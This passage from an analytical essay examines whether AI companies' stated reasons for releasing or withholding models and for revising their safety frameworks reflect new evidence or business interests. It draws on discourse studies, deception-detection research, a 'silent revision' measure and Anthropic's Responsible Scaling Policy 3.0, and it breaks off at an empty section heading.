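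These groups have interests of their own. Researchers build reputations by publishing, and donors may pay for openness itself. In August 2025 the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia committed $152 million to an Ai2 project to build open models for science, and Nvidia sells the processors that such models run on. These groups' models have been smaller and weaker than the best commercial ones. We therefore cannot tell from their openness whether they would publish a model as capable as Muse Wonder, which none of them could afford to train.

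### Comparing the moves

| Date and decision | Stated reason | Business position | Rival's move | New evidence about risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023: Meta opens Llama 2 | Wider testing, innovation | Advertising; no sales of model access | OpenAI leads with GPT-4 | Leak of first Llama, with no obvious disaster |
| February 2024: Mistral sells its best model as closed | No new safety reason | Needs revenue; Microsoft partnership | Larger rivals sell API access | None cited |
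| March 2024: xAI opens Grok-1 | Openness | Behind the leaders; Musk suing OpenAI | OpenAI stays closed | None cited |
| January 2025: DeepSeek opens R1 | Culture, talent | Hedge fund pays | OpenAI sells a similar model | None cited |
| July 2025: Meta announces caution | Safety of superintelligence | Llama 4 disappoints; heavy spending | DeepSeek gains ground | None specific to a Meta model |
| August 2025: OpenAI opens gpt-oss | Wider access, American and democratic values | Sells stronger closed models | Chinese open models spread | Worst-case study |
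| April 2026: Meta closes Muse Spark | Open models to come later | Preparing to sell access | OpenAI and Anthropic lead | "High risk" before safeguards |
| August–October 2026: Meta opens Glimmer and Muse Spark | Balance of power, American leadership | Sells access; stronger model closed by October | Chinese models close to the frontier | Hacking incident; tests of the open version |

The commercial companies mostly changed their release policies when their own business positions changed. If they had been responding to shared evidence, we would not expect Meta to become more cautious just as OpenAI became less so, or Mistral to withhold the weights of its best model three weeks before xAI released those of Grok-1. OpenAI is the clearest exception, because it directly tested the danger of open weights before publishing them, though it had decided in principle to release an open model months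 earlier.

Meta and OpenAI may not really have disagreed in 2025. Zuckerberg was writing about future superintelligence, while OpenAI was publishing a model weaker than o3. Both could have followed the same rule of opening models below some level of danger and withholding those above it. By October 2026 both companies were doing this in practice. A shared view of risk would produce this result, but so would the business model they now shared, since Meta had started selling access too. A company that earns money from its best model would keep it closed and open a weaker one even if neither was dangerous.

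### Weaknesses of the comparison

The timing of these decisions is limited evidence of business motives, because there are few companies and something commercially important happens to each of them almost every month. The five changes of direction are Mistral's and xAI's in 2024, OpenAI's in 2025, and Meta's two, first toward closed models and then toward open ones. Suppose any given date has a 0.7 probability of falling near a change in a company's business position. If business had nothing to do with the decisions, all five would still fall near such a change with a probability of 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. Even if business motives guaranteed that all five would, the likelihood ratio in favor of business would be only about 6. The five cases are also not independent, because Chinese open models put pressure on OpenAI, Meta and Mistral alike. With only two independent cases, the ratio would fall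 to about 2.

Rising capability complicates this comparison, as it did OpenAI's record. Comparing companies at the same date removes some of the problem, but their models were seldom equally capable. The developers that released the weights of their best models, such as DeepSeek and Ai2, were usually behind the leaders, so they had less to lose commercially and could argue more plausibly that their models added little danger.

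Choosing companies because they reversed their release policies makes stated reasons look less stable than they usually are. Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model, and Ai2 has published its OLMo models from the beginning. Neither changed direction as evidence accumulated, perhaps because each settled its view of the risk early or because its income never gave it a reason to change. A list of reversals may also leave out companies that learn gradually. EleutherAI's work on filtering is a change in response to risk that would not appear in a table of opened and closed models.

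Muse Wonder is a cleaner test because Wang gave both security and performance as reasons for keeping it closed. If security is the main reason, Meta will probably wait until tests show that the model stays safe after someone tries to remove its safeguards, or until defenders have dealt with the dangers it poses. If performance is the main reason, Meta will probably release the weights soon after it has a better model to sell, whatever the tests show.

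## Analysis of the language of company statements

Comparing release decisions means reducing a company's reasons to a word or two, such as "safety" or "competition", which can hide differences. OpenAI cited safety in 2018 as a reason to publish less and in 2025 as a reason to keep releasing models. Researchers who analyze language examine the whole statement for what the writers emphasize, whom they make responsible and what they leave out.

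### Discourse, frames and word counts

In critical discourse analysis, researchers treat language as a form of social action that can create or protect power. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) adapts the linguist Norman Fairclough's version of the method to study AI executives. The analyst chooses a set of texts and examines them in three stages. The first, description, covers vocabulary and grammar. In the sentence "AI will transform work", for example, the subject is AI rather than a company. The second, interpretation, covers how people produced the text and how others may read it. A reader of that sentence might conclude that the change is inevitable. The third, explanation, relates the wording to social conditions, such as who benefits if people think they can't stop the change.

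Critics of this kind of analysis object that the analyst's politics can influence the result, the procedures are loose and the conclusions lack empirical support. To meet these objections, Pérez-Urbina set criteria for choosing 14 texts by seven executives and investors, published between 2017 and 2025, and coded them sentence by sentence. The codes record faith in technology and ways of responding to concerns, from acknowledging a risk to dismissing it. Pérez-Urbina counted coded sentences per 1,000 words to account for differences in length. Faith in technology generally became more prominent after the launch of ChatGPT, and the executives and investors often acknowledged a risk only as a way to introduce a technological solution.

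With two texts per author, a difference in topic can be mistaken for a change in the author's views. A 2023 text by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, scored as strongly critical of faith in technology, while his 2024 text was much more hopeful. The first was about Anthropic's safety policy, and the second was an essay on the good that AI could do. Pérez-Urbina also deliberately preferred pairs of different types, such as a blog post and a newspaper article, which gives a fuller picture of each author but makes comparisons over time less reliable.

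Frame analysis studies how writers define an issue. Researchers collect texts on one subject and record what each writer presents as the problem, its cause, the people responsible and the remedy. They then group texts that combine these elements in similar ways and compare the groups across speakers or dates. In 2019, for example, OpenAI defined the problem with GPT-2 as malicious use and proposed a delayed release, while its critics defined the problem as secrecy and exaggeration and called for publication.

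*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) reviews research on how AI is framed. One study it covers proposed four narratives in news coverage: existential risk, immediate risks to society, a balance of risks, and effective accelerationism, the view that technology should advance as fast as possible. Johnson and Verdicchio argued for a frame in which an AI system includes the people involved as well as the software, because debates about autonomous machines can obscure human decisions. A new frame in a company's statements doesn't establish whether the company changed its views or only how it presents them.

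In quantitative content analysis, researchers choose a set of texts, remove material such as footnotes, and group related words, so that "safe", "safely" and "safety" count as one concept. They then count each concept by year or document type. Fast and Horvitz used keywords and measures of tone to study 30 years of AI coverage in The New York Times. They found growing concern about losing control of AI, along with hope for benefits in areas such as healthcare.

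Keyword counts can find only what researchers thought to look for. A topic model instead groups words or phrases that occur together or have similar meanings. Other people can repeat a count more easily than a close reading, but researchers still choose the keywords, read and name the topic groups, and decide what the numbers mean.

### Responsibility and accountability in 75 documents

In *What is Safety?*, De, Lima and Zou (2026) used critical discourse analysis to study how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic write about safety. They chose these companies because their chatbots were popular, and used Google to search each company's website for seven words: harm, responsibility, trust, safety, transparency, accountability and mitigation. They worked from the top 25 results for each company and removed duplicates, marketing and anything by outside authors. By July 2025 they had 38 updates, 28 opinion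 pieces and 9 help or research documents, 75 in total.

The first author read a random sample of the documents and drafted codes for their content, such as "developer responsibility" and "enforcement limitations". Two of the researchers revised the codes, tried them independently on five more documents per company and revised them again. The first author then coded the whole set, and coded it again for strategies such as metaphor. The team compared the coded passages, looking for explicit claims, omissions and other possible interpretations.

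De and colleagues found that the companies spread responsibility for future safety by describing their own tests and committees, expecting users to follow rules and report problems, and asking governments to act. Accountability, which the researchers defined as an obligation to explain and justify actual harm, was less clear, as the companies seldom specified who would face consequences if a model hurt someone. Google advised governments to be cautious about changing liability law, and Anthropic wanted regulation to be as "surgical" as possible.

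The companies also described safety as a process that they could not finish before release. OpenAI wrote that it could learn only so much in a laboratory, and Google wrote that the risks would change over time. De and colleagues argue that a company that has called harm unpredictable can later claim that nobody could have prevented it. But the companies may also be right, since OpenAI's partners did learn things about GPT-2 by studying it after the first release.

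The study is good evidence of how the companies assign responsibility but weaker evidence of why, because lawyers would advise even a sincere company not to accept liability in advance. The study doesn't compare AI companies with those in another industry, so we don't know whether they are unusually vague. It also defines safety broadly, to include equitable access and accountability, which makes it easier to find that a company has left something out.

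One interpretation by De and colleagues illustrates the critics' concern about bias. Google had written that leaving companies alone to set standards for some contentious uses of AI would be undemocratic. De and colleagues took this concession as a way for Google to reinforce its authority over routine matters. They would presumably have drawn the same conclusion if Google had claimed authority over the contentious uses too, in which case Google's statement is not evidence for it.

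De and colleagues acknowledge that their readings depend on interpretation and do not generalize. They also recommend long-term studies, because a single collection of documents cannot show whether companies have changed how they write about safety.

### Ten years of words at OpenAI

In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) looked for changes over time in 454 documents that OpenAI published between December 2015 and July 2025 (424 website articles and 30 research publications). They grouped words into 75 concepts and counted each concept by year. They also extracted two- and three-word phrases, then used software to represent each phrase's meaning as a list of numbers and group phrases with similar numbers. The researchers named the groups themselves. They then read the documents that mentioned ethics to see how OpenAI used the word.

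Only 16 of the 424 web articles, or 3.8%, contained "ethics" or a related word such as "ethical", and 11 of those contained it once. It appeared most often in the announcement of a new chief compliance officer, whose previous job title at Uber included it. OpenAI had tagged 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of those contained the word in their text. In its 2024 web articles, OpenAI used "safe" or "safety" 687 times and "risk" 386 times.

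OpenAI's researchers mentioned ethics more often in academic work than in web articles. Wilfley and colleagues found the word in 31 of 180 publications, or 17.2%, and suggested that academic readers and co-authors expect it. Length could also explain part of the difference, because research papers are usually much longer than web articles and so more likely to contain any given word at least once.

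Yearly totals of how often a company uses a word can mislead when the amount it publishes changes. Suppose a company publishes 100,000 words in 2020 and uses "safety" 200 times. In 2024 it publishes 500,000 words and uses "safety" 687 times. The count has more than tripled, but the rate has fallen from 2 per 1,000 words to about 1.4. A researcher who looked only at the totals would conclude that the company had come to emphasize safety more, even though the word made up a smaller share of what the company wrote.

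Wilfley and colleagues report annual counts and describe no correction for how much OpenAI published each year, so the 687 mentions of "safe" or "safety" in 2024 do not show that OpenAI emphasized safety more than before. The 2025 total is also hard to compare with earlier ones because it covers only part of the year. Comparing words within a single year is more reliable because the ratio does not depend on how much OpenAI published. In 2024, OpenAI used "safe" or "safety" about 98 times as often as "ethics", which it mentioned seven times.

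Dividing by the number of words would not correct for changes in the type of text a company publishes. A company that starts to publish more safety reports will use the word "safety" more often, even if its product announcements stay the same. In OpenAI's news section, the number of articles tagged "Safety" rose from two in 2022 to 13 in 2023 and fell to ten in 2024, the year mentions of the word peaked. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing similar documents, such as the launch announcements of successive models.

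Words also change their meaning. OpenAI used "policy" frequently in 2017 and 2018, usually to mean the rule by which a program chooses its next action. The word became less common, then returned in 2023 and 2024, increasingly in phrases such as "usage policy" and "policy proposals". Wilfley and colleagues found this change in meaning by looking at the surrounding phrases. Word counts alone could wrongly suggest that OpenAI had lost interest in government and regained it. The surrounding phrases also show that some mentions of "safety" were parts of names, such as Safety Gym, a set of test environments, and later the company's Safety and Security Committee.

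Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI engaged in significant "ethics washing", which means using ethics to improve a company's reputation without letting it limit what the company does. The word counts do not establish this. A company that hardly mentions ethics gets little reputational benefit from the word, although it could use "safety" for the same purpose, as the researchers suggest. To show that OpenAI used either word this way, they would have to compare its language with its decisions, which they leave to future research.

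### OpenAI's account of its own change of view

OpenAI has also described how its understanding of safety changed, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, a recent post when Fortune reported on it in March 2025. OpenAI said it used to expect human-level AI, or AGI, to arrive in a sudden leap, but now saw it as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. It argued that if AI improves gradually, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from people's use of the current one, which it calls iterative deployment.

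The table codes the main claims by their role in the explanation and by what a reader could compare them with.

| OpenAI's claim | Role | What a reader could check |
|---|---|---|
| It once expected a sudden leap to AGI and now expects gradual progress | Cause of the change | Its earlier statements; it gives no date or finding for the change |
| It withheld GPT-2 out of "outsized caution" | Account of the past | Its 2019 announcement and reports |
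| Models have become steadily more useful | Support for the new view | Past test results, though different tests may disagree |
| Releasing a model helps make the next one safer | Principle that follows | Cases in which use revealed a danger; it describes none |
| It may limit some future models to trusted users | Exception | What it does when it has such a model |

OpenAI attributes its new policy to a change of belief but does not say what changed the belief. It cites no incident or test result, only the observation that models have improved steadily. It compares the launch of ChatGPT to a Rorschach test, because people who expected a sudden leap thought the launch harmed safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn. By that account, the launch did not settle which view was right. A company that had learned from experience might be unable to name one decisive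 event, but without one, outsiders cannot check whether evidence came before the new policy.

The practice also predates the 2025 explanation. De and colleagues quote a document, written when GPT-4 was OpenAI's latest model, in which the company already described releasing systems gradually to more people and improving them along the way. OpenAI may therefore have written the 2025 post partly to justify an existing practice. The explanation could still be true, since people often work out their reasons after they act.

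OpenAI wrote that if AI advances in sudden leaps, a company can only practice for the decisive moment by being more cautious than its current systems seem to require, and that it had taken this approach with GPT-2. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who took part in the GPT-2 release decision, accused the company of rewriting history. He said that none of the caution depended on expecting a sudden leap, and that the staged release was an early example of iterative deployment (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history*).

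The 2019 record mostly supports Brundage, because OpenAI cited possible misuse as the reason for the delay and released the model in stages. But OpenAI also connected the decision to the Charter's prediction that it would publish less, which sounds a little like practice for later systems. Brundage also has an interest in defending a decision he helped make. An important difference is that in 2019 OpenAI held back its largest model while it looked for evidence of harm, whereas under iterative deployment it releases a model partly to get that evidence.

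The 2025 post also differs from OpenAI's 2024 comment to the US government, which described the staged release of GPT-2 as a sensible precaution. The post called that precaution "outsized", but OpenAI mentioned no new finding about GPT-2 to explain the change. The earlier description helped OpenAI show the government that it released models responsibly, and the later one helped it argue for learning through release. The change fits reframing better than updating, although a company that had changed its view of AI progress might sincerely judge its past differently.

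OpenAI does not mention in the post that it earns money from releasing models, though in 2020 it listed revenue first among its reasons for offering GPT-3 through an API. The omission is reasonable in a document about safety, but it leaves readers with only one of OpenAI's reasons for a policy that also benefits its business.

Outside readers disagreed about what OpenAI would do with the language in the post. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that OpenAI seemed to be offering "potential future justifications" for actions that might not match its past standards. Brundage thought OpenAI was shifting the burden of proof, so that anyone who wanted to delay a release would need overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. But thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, called the post mostly very good and praised OpenAI's openness, while strongly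 disagreeing with several of the post's main assumptions.

### Grammar and kept promises

Analysts trying to judge whether a company means what it says have also studied its grammar, which writers may control less carefully than content. *The Grammar of Decoupling* (Crilly, Hansen and Zollo, 2016) analyzes 261 interviews from a study of 12 multinational companies and the outsiders who dealt with them. Some of the companies carried out their sustainability policies, while others had policies they did not put into practice, which is known as decoupling. Both groups covered the same points in their reports, but the companies that carried out their policies used more complex language. Specialist outsiders could detect the difference, while generalists and people with conflicts of interest could not.

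According to Crilly's *Weasel words*, companies that did not carry out their policies often joined goals with "and", as in a promise to do well for shareholders and for the planet. Those that did were more likely to use words such as "if", "not" and "never", and to admit that goals can conflict. Crilly also treats frequent use of the future tense, great certainty and an inclusive "we" as warning signs. The reasoning is that people who have tried to carry out a policy know where it is difficult, and this affects how they talk about it.

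OpenAI's 2025 post contains signs of both kinds. The company admits it isn't certain that all its beliefs are correct, and it warns that lessons from earlier models may not apply to later ones. But it also uses "we" constantly and describes several safety methods that it still hopes to develop. Crilly's signs have no scores for weighing them against each other, and they may work less well for AI companies. Researchers tend to qualify their claims out of professional habit, so a post written by researchers may sound more sincere than one written by the same company's marketing department.

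Crilly and his co-authors also needed to know which companies had kept their promises before they could compare the companies' language. Few outsiders know this about AI companies. Even a reliable sign of decoupling would not show that a company had lied, because the company might only be muddling through, like some of those that Crilly and his colleagues studied in 2012.

### Deceptive earnings calls

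Accounting researchers have tested language against a clearer record of the truth. *Detecting Deceptive Discussions in Conference Calls* (Larcker and Zakolyukina, 2012) used 29,663 transcripts of calls in which US companies discussed their quarterly results between 2003 and 2007. It labeled a call deceptive if the company later had to make a serious correction to its accounts for that quarter. It used four definitions of "serious". Under the strictest, a correction counted only if the US financial regulator had charged the company or its executives with fraud or a material misstatement.

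For each call, they counted the words that a chief executive or chief financial officer used in categories such as emotion, certainty and self-reference, and adjusted the counts for length. They fitted a statistical model to nine tenths of the calls, tested it on the rest, and repeated this with different splits of the data. Deceptive executives in both roles referred more often to general knowledge, with phrases such as "you know", and less often to shareholder value. Deceptive chief executives also used more extremely positive words and fewer words expressing anxiety.

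The model did slightly better than chance. Given one deceptive call and one truthful call, both chosen at random, it would rate the deceptive one as more suspicious between 57% and 67% of the time, depending on the executive and the definition, compared with 50% for guessing. It did best for chief financial officers under the strictest definition.

Under that definition, only 1.72% of the financial officers' calls were deceptive. When the researchers set the model to flag roughly the most suspicious tenth of calls, it flagged 27.3% of the deceptive calls and 9.7% of the truthful ones. A flag is useful evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.8 (27.3 ÷ 9.7), but because deception was so rare, more than 95% of the flagged calls were truthful. The model classified 89% of calls correctly at this setting, whereas labeling every call truthful would have been correct about 98% of the time.

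A later model appears much more accurate. Jonathan Bundy of Arizona State University and his team combined 22 features of language to detect deceptive chief executives with about 84% accuracy (ASU News, 2023). Even this would produce many false alarms if deception were rare. If a model recognized 84% of deceptive statements and 84% of truthful ones, and 1.72% of statements were deceptive, only about 8% of the statements it flagged would be deceptive.

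Bundy also said it was hard to tell why the model classified a particular text as it did. The model's examples of deception came only from executives who had been caught, and those who escape notice may speak differently. Because the algorithm is public, companies could also use it to revise a statement until it seemed honest, and AI companies have language models that could help.

A deception model would be even less reliable for statements about AI risk. Larcker and Zakolyukina chose live calls partly because several people write and edit formal reports, which leaves fewer traces of any one speaker. Most statements explaining AI companies' release decisions are edited too. The subject also affects the word counts. Deceptive chief executives used fewer anxious words about their results, but an AI company warning of disaster will use many whether or not it is sincere.

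Larcker and Zakolyukina assumed that the executives knew their accounts were false. An AI executive who calls a model too dangerous to release is making a forecast. The executive may sincerely believe that forecast even if a conflict of interest has biased it, in which case even a perfect test for lying would not flag the statement.

### Emphasis, omission and responsibility

Language analysis is more reliable for describing what a company tells the public than for judging whether it is sincere. Researchers can study emphasis and assigned responsibility without guessing what the writers believed. Emphasis is the easiest feature to measure, provided that researchers correct for length and compare similar documents. To identify assigned responsibility, they can check whether a sentence names the company, its users or the government as having to act.

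An omission from a company statement means little unless there was reason to expect the missing content. Omissions are most informative when the company had included the same point in an earlier statement about the same decision, as when OpenAI shortened its explanation for the GPT-3 API. Researchers who instead compare a statement with their own idea of what the company should have discussed will always find omissions.

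Analysts also assume that they are reading a company's original text, but OpenAI's founding announcement has changed since it was published. Labels can change too. Wilfley and colleagues found that a 2023 article first tagged "Safety & Alignment" now appears only under "Safety". The researchers describe their collection as a snapshot of what OpenAI chose to publish, so later edits may have affected their counts for earlier years. Copies archived at the time of publication would solve this problem where they exist.

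With dated copies, researchers could use the language of company statements to help distinguish updating from reframing. If OpenAI's staff had learned of a danger, we would expect it to appear first in technical publications, along with the tests that revealed it, and later in articles for the general public. If a new reason appeared first in articles for customers or officials, with no technical work behind it, reframing would be more likely. Wilfley and colleagues separated web articles from research publications but did not examine which came first.

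## Comparison of successive versions of published policies

Readers can compare dated versions of the same policy more exactly than two speeches or blog posts, because they can see how a sentence changed. The most useful policies for this purpose are safety frameworks, in which companies state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other developers have followed. In a framework, a company turns its stated reasons about danger into rules, so a change in the rules can show which reasons it is still willing to act on.

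Many frameworks are too vague for a useful comparison between versions. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, so they can keep these promises whatever they do. The paper also found that some commitments had weakened between versions without a clear justification. It pointed out that unless companies list and explain their changes, outsiders can't easily distinguish a weakening from a sensible adaptation.

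### The silent revision rate

In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much of each revision companies told their readers about. The study covers the public versions of all twelve developers' frameworks, in 43 files, with nine companion documents. Zhu also collected whatever each company had published about each revision, such as a list of changes, an announcement or a redline (a copy with every insertion and deletion marked). Seven companies had published at least two versions. From these, Zhu chose twelve pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments through them.

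A commitment is any statement in which a company pledges to follow a practice, whether it uses "must" or only "may". For each commitment in the earlier version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the later one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or moved it to a companion document or a list of non-binding recommendations. Zhu counted commitments with no predecessor as additions, and those that became stronger in one respect but weaker in another as weakened.

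A change was material if it altered the commitment's scope, its trigger, who had to act, how strong the obligation was, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a test result. Zhu classified a material change as announced if someone who read only the company's own account of the revision would learn which commitment had changed and in what direction. It was partially announced if the company named the commitment, or the class it belonged to, without giving the direction or substance of the change. It was silent if the company published an account that did not identify even the class.

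Microsoft only partly announced one of its changes. It had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, and in 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve. In its list of changes, Microsoft wrote that it was "adjusting the update cadence" to match its regulatory obligations, but did not mention that the interval had doubled.

The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that a company did not identify. Zhu calculated it in two ways:

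strict rate = (silent changes + partially announced changes) ÷ all material changes

lenient rate = silent changes ÷ all material changes

In April 2025, OpenAI replaced the 2023 test version of its Preparedness Framework and published a list of 12 changes. Zhu found 42 material changes, of which OpenAI had announced 18 in full and 14 in part. It had not announced the other 10.

strict rate = (10 + 14) ÷ 42 = 0.57

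lenient rate = 10 ÷ 42 = 0.24

OpenAI announced one of the most contentious changes, which allowed it to adjust its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable protection. But it did not mention that it had weakened a promise to "continue to enable external research and government access" for testing its models. The new version left outside testing to OpenAI's discretion. The rate gives these two changes equal weight, so it measures how completely a company discloses its changes but can't show whether the company hid the most important ones.

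### Results from eight revisions

For eight of the twelve pairs, the company published some account of its changes. Zhu found 392 material changes in these pairs, of which 64% were silent by the strict measure and 30% by the lenient one. The strict rate ranged from 48% for Google DeepMind's April 2026 revision to 86% for Microsoft's. The other four pairs were from xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions, so it has no rate.

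Long explanations were not much more informative than short ones, but companies that listed more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unidentified. Eight revisions are too few to measure either relationship precisely. When Zhu counted sections of a framework instead of single commitments, the strict rate fell to 49% and the lenient rate to 20%.

Across all twelve pairs, companies materially changed 306 existing commitments, and 75% of these changes weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. They also added 173 new commitments. If every addition counted as a strengthening, that share would fall to about 48%. These counts do not measure whether the new commitments were strong enough to compensate for the changes to the old ones.

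By the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. Zhu considers two explanations from organizational sociology. Structural secrecy, in which specialization keeps information from spreading, would explain why a company's list of changes is incomplete, but not why unfavorable changes are missing more often. Decoupling of policy from practice would explain both, because an organization keeping up appearances will describe what it adds more readily than what it loosens. Zhu thinks decoupling fits better but does not infer an intention to mislead, since the people who write these lists may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures.

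The evidence for this difference is moderate. It appeared in seven of the eight revisions, which would happen in at least seven only about 3.5% of the time if either direction were equally likely in each. But some revisions contained just two or four strengthenings, so a single change could reverse the result in those revisions. The difference nearly disappears under the lenient measure, which counts 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings as silent. Companies mentioned the general subject of a weakened commitment about as often as that of a strengthened one, but they were less likely to make clear which way the weakened commitment had changed.

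### Weaknesses of the measure

Zhu was the only person who coded the commitments, and had also written the rules, held the hypothesis and settled the disagreements. A version of Anthropic's Claude assisted with the first pass, and Claude models did the independent checks. Two of the models agreed almost completely with Zhu's final codes on which changes were material. Their agreement on whether a company had announced those changes was only about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667. Most of these disagreements were over whether an announcement was full or partial.

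When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is more stable, but it counts a vague mention as silence. Anthropic made all the models that judged its own and its rivals' policies. There is no obvious sign that this helped Anthropic, whose largest revision had a strict rate slightly above the overall one.

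Zhu did not compare AI companies with other industries, so we don't know whether banks or drug companies explain more of the changes to their own policies. A high rate also doesn't show why a company made a change, and an announced change can still deserve suspicion. For example, Meta's framework had listed "Do not release" as the response for models that reached its "high" risk threshold. On 7 April 2026 Meta changed this to "Deploy with mitigations" and listed the change openly. The next day it introduced Muse Spark, which Meta had rated "high risk" before safeguards in its own tests.

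The old rule also required Meta to reduce the risk to moderate levels, so it might have allowed the release once the safeguards were in place. Meta may have learned from testing Muse Spark that its safeguards worked, or it may have wanted a rule that clearly permitted a model it was about to launch. Either could explain a revision at about that time, so the timing does not show which explanation is correct.

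### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0

Zhu found 86 material changes in one revision of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, more than in any other revision Zhu examined. When Anthropic introduced the policy in 2023, it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk below acceptable levels. It grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with stricter ones for more capable models. The third level, ASL-3, protects mainly against people with limited resources who want to make chemical or biological weapons, and against theft of the model's weights by non-state groups.

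Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set out what the company would do if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. It would first use temporary measures that gave the same assurance. If these failed, it would withdraw the model from use or delete its weights, depending on which safeguard was missing. It would also pause the training of equally capable models until its security was adequate. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced most of this.

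| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Pause training if the required security is missing | Delay highly capable models only if Anthropic has a clear lead, or if all such competitors have strong safeguards that it can't yet match |
| Theft of weights by states | Company must protect against it at the highest thresholds | Recommended for the whole industry |
| Automated AI research | Written case that risks are acceptable once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Public goals and risk reports, with a strong safety argument recommended for the industry at a higher threshold |
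| Cyberattacks | On a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards | List removed |
| Full assessment | After a large gain in capability or six months of improvements | Risk report every three to six months |

Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections and added new duties. It must now publish a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", and grade its own progress. If it considers a model significantly dangerous in absolute terms, it must acknowledge this in its risk reports, even when the model adds little to the danger from rivals' models. It also promised outside review of some reports on very capable models.

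The earlier promise had always included an exception, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor being about to cause a catastrophe. The next version extended the exception to cases where any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The exception was in a footnote in version 2.2, but in 2026 it became the default. Anthropic now begins with a lower level of protection and promises more only if it has a clear lead or its competitors do the same.

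Anthropic had also softened its promise to pause well before 2026. Zhu found that in October 2024 the company dropped its commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment when safeguards were not ready, and promised instead to "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Version 2.2 still contained a narrower promise to pause training. Anthropic did not identify the October 2024 change in its account, so someone who read only the 2026 announcement would see a sudden reversal rather than several steps.

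### Anthropic's reasons for the change

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement. First, tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed its thresholds. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that it was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had acted slowly and now gave priority to competitiveness. Third, one company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone.

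Anthropic also cited competition, writing in the policy that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told TIME that "it wouldn’t actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported. According to Semafor, an executive also told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

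The problem with the tests is the best evidence that Anthropic was updating, because the company described specific difficulties it had met while applying its policy. But it could already handle unclear results by applying the stricter safeguards as a precaution, as it did in May 2025. Although unclear thresholds are a good reason to improve the tests or the thresholds, they do not by themselves explain why Anthropic would no longer promise to pause.

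Williams and Freund describe a further argument that connects the two. Under the old policy, declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or stop, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. Dropping the penalty could make its assessments more honest. The argument is plausible, and it involves admitting that commercial pressure could distort the company's judgment. But the same reasoning would justify removing the penalty from almost any safety rule, since every penalty gives people a reason to deny that they have triggered it.

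Anthropic's argument about competition predated the 2026 revision. Its 2023 policy already included an exception in case a competitor was reckless, and in 2026 the company wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, had been pushing for it since February 2025, so no single event in early 2026 explains it. Anthropic also said it wanted to restructure the policy before reaching the higher levels. A company would want to remove the promise to pause before it applied if it had come to see a unilateral pause as useless, or if it did not want to lose money by keeping the promise.

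Google DeepMind and OpenAI also gave themselves more room to consider rivals in their 2025 revisions. OpenAI's revision applies to safeguards, while Google DeepMind's lets it consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models when deciding on deployment. The three companies might have reached the same conclusion because it is correct, but Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could let the whole industry weaken its standards together, since each company's release lowers the standard for the next.

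### Critics and defenders of version 3.0

Futurism compared Anthropic to OpenAI, which some of Anthropic's founders had left, and suggested that Anthropic might be following the same path as its rivals. Williams and Freund also reacted badly at first, mainly because they thought Anthropic had become more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They argued that a pause would have been a credible public signal of danger, whereas a report that called the risk unacceptable but still justified deployment would attract less attention. They worried that other companies would copy the weaker commitments without the new reports. They also said that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should be pressing harder for regulation.

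They became more favorable after studying the policy closely. They thought Anthropic had three options. It could keep its promise and fall behind when it had to pause. It could keep the promise and use the exception, which would tempt it to understate how much danger it was adding. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third because they doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused. But they wrote that the company had let people believe the promise was binding, and that it would still set its own goals and judge its own progress.

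This dispute also affects how much such a promise is worth as a costly signal. Anthropic could revise its policy with its board's approval, so it could avoid breaking the promise by changing it first. The change was still somewhat embarrassing, and Williams and Freund report that some people lost trust in the company, but this probably hurt Anthropic much less than stopping the training of a leading model would have.

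### What Anthropic's account left out

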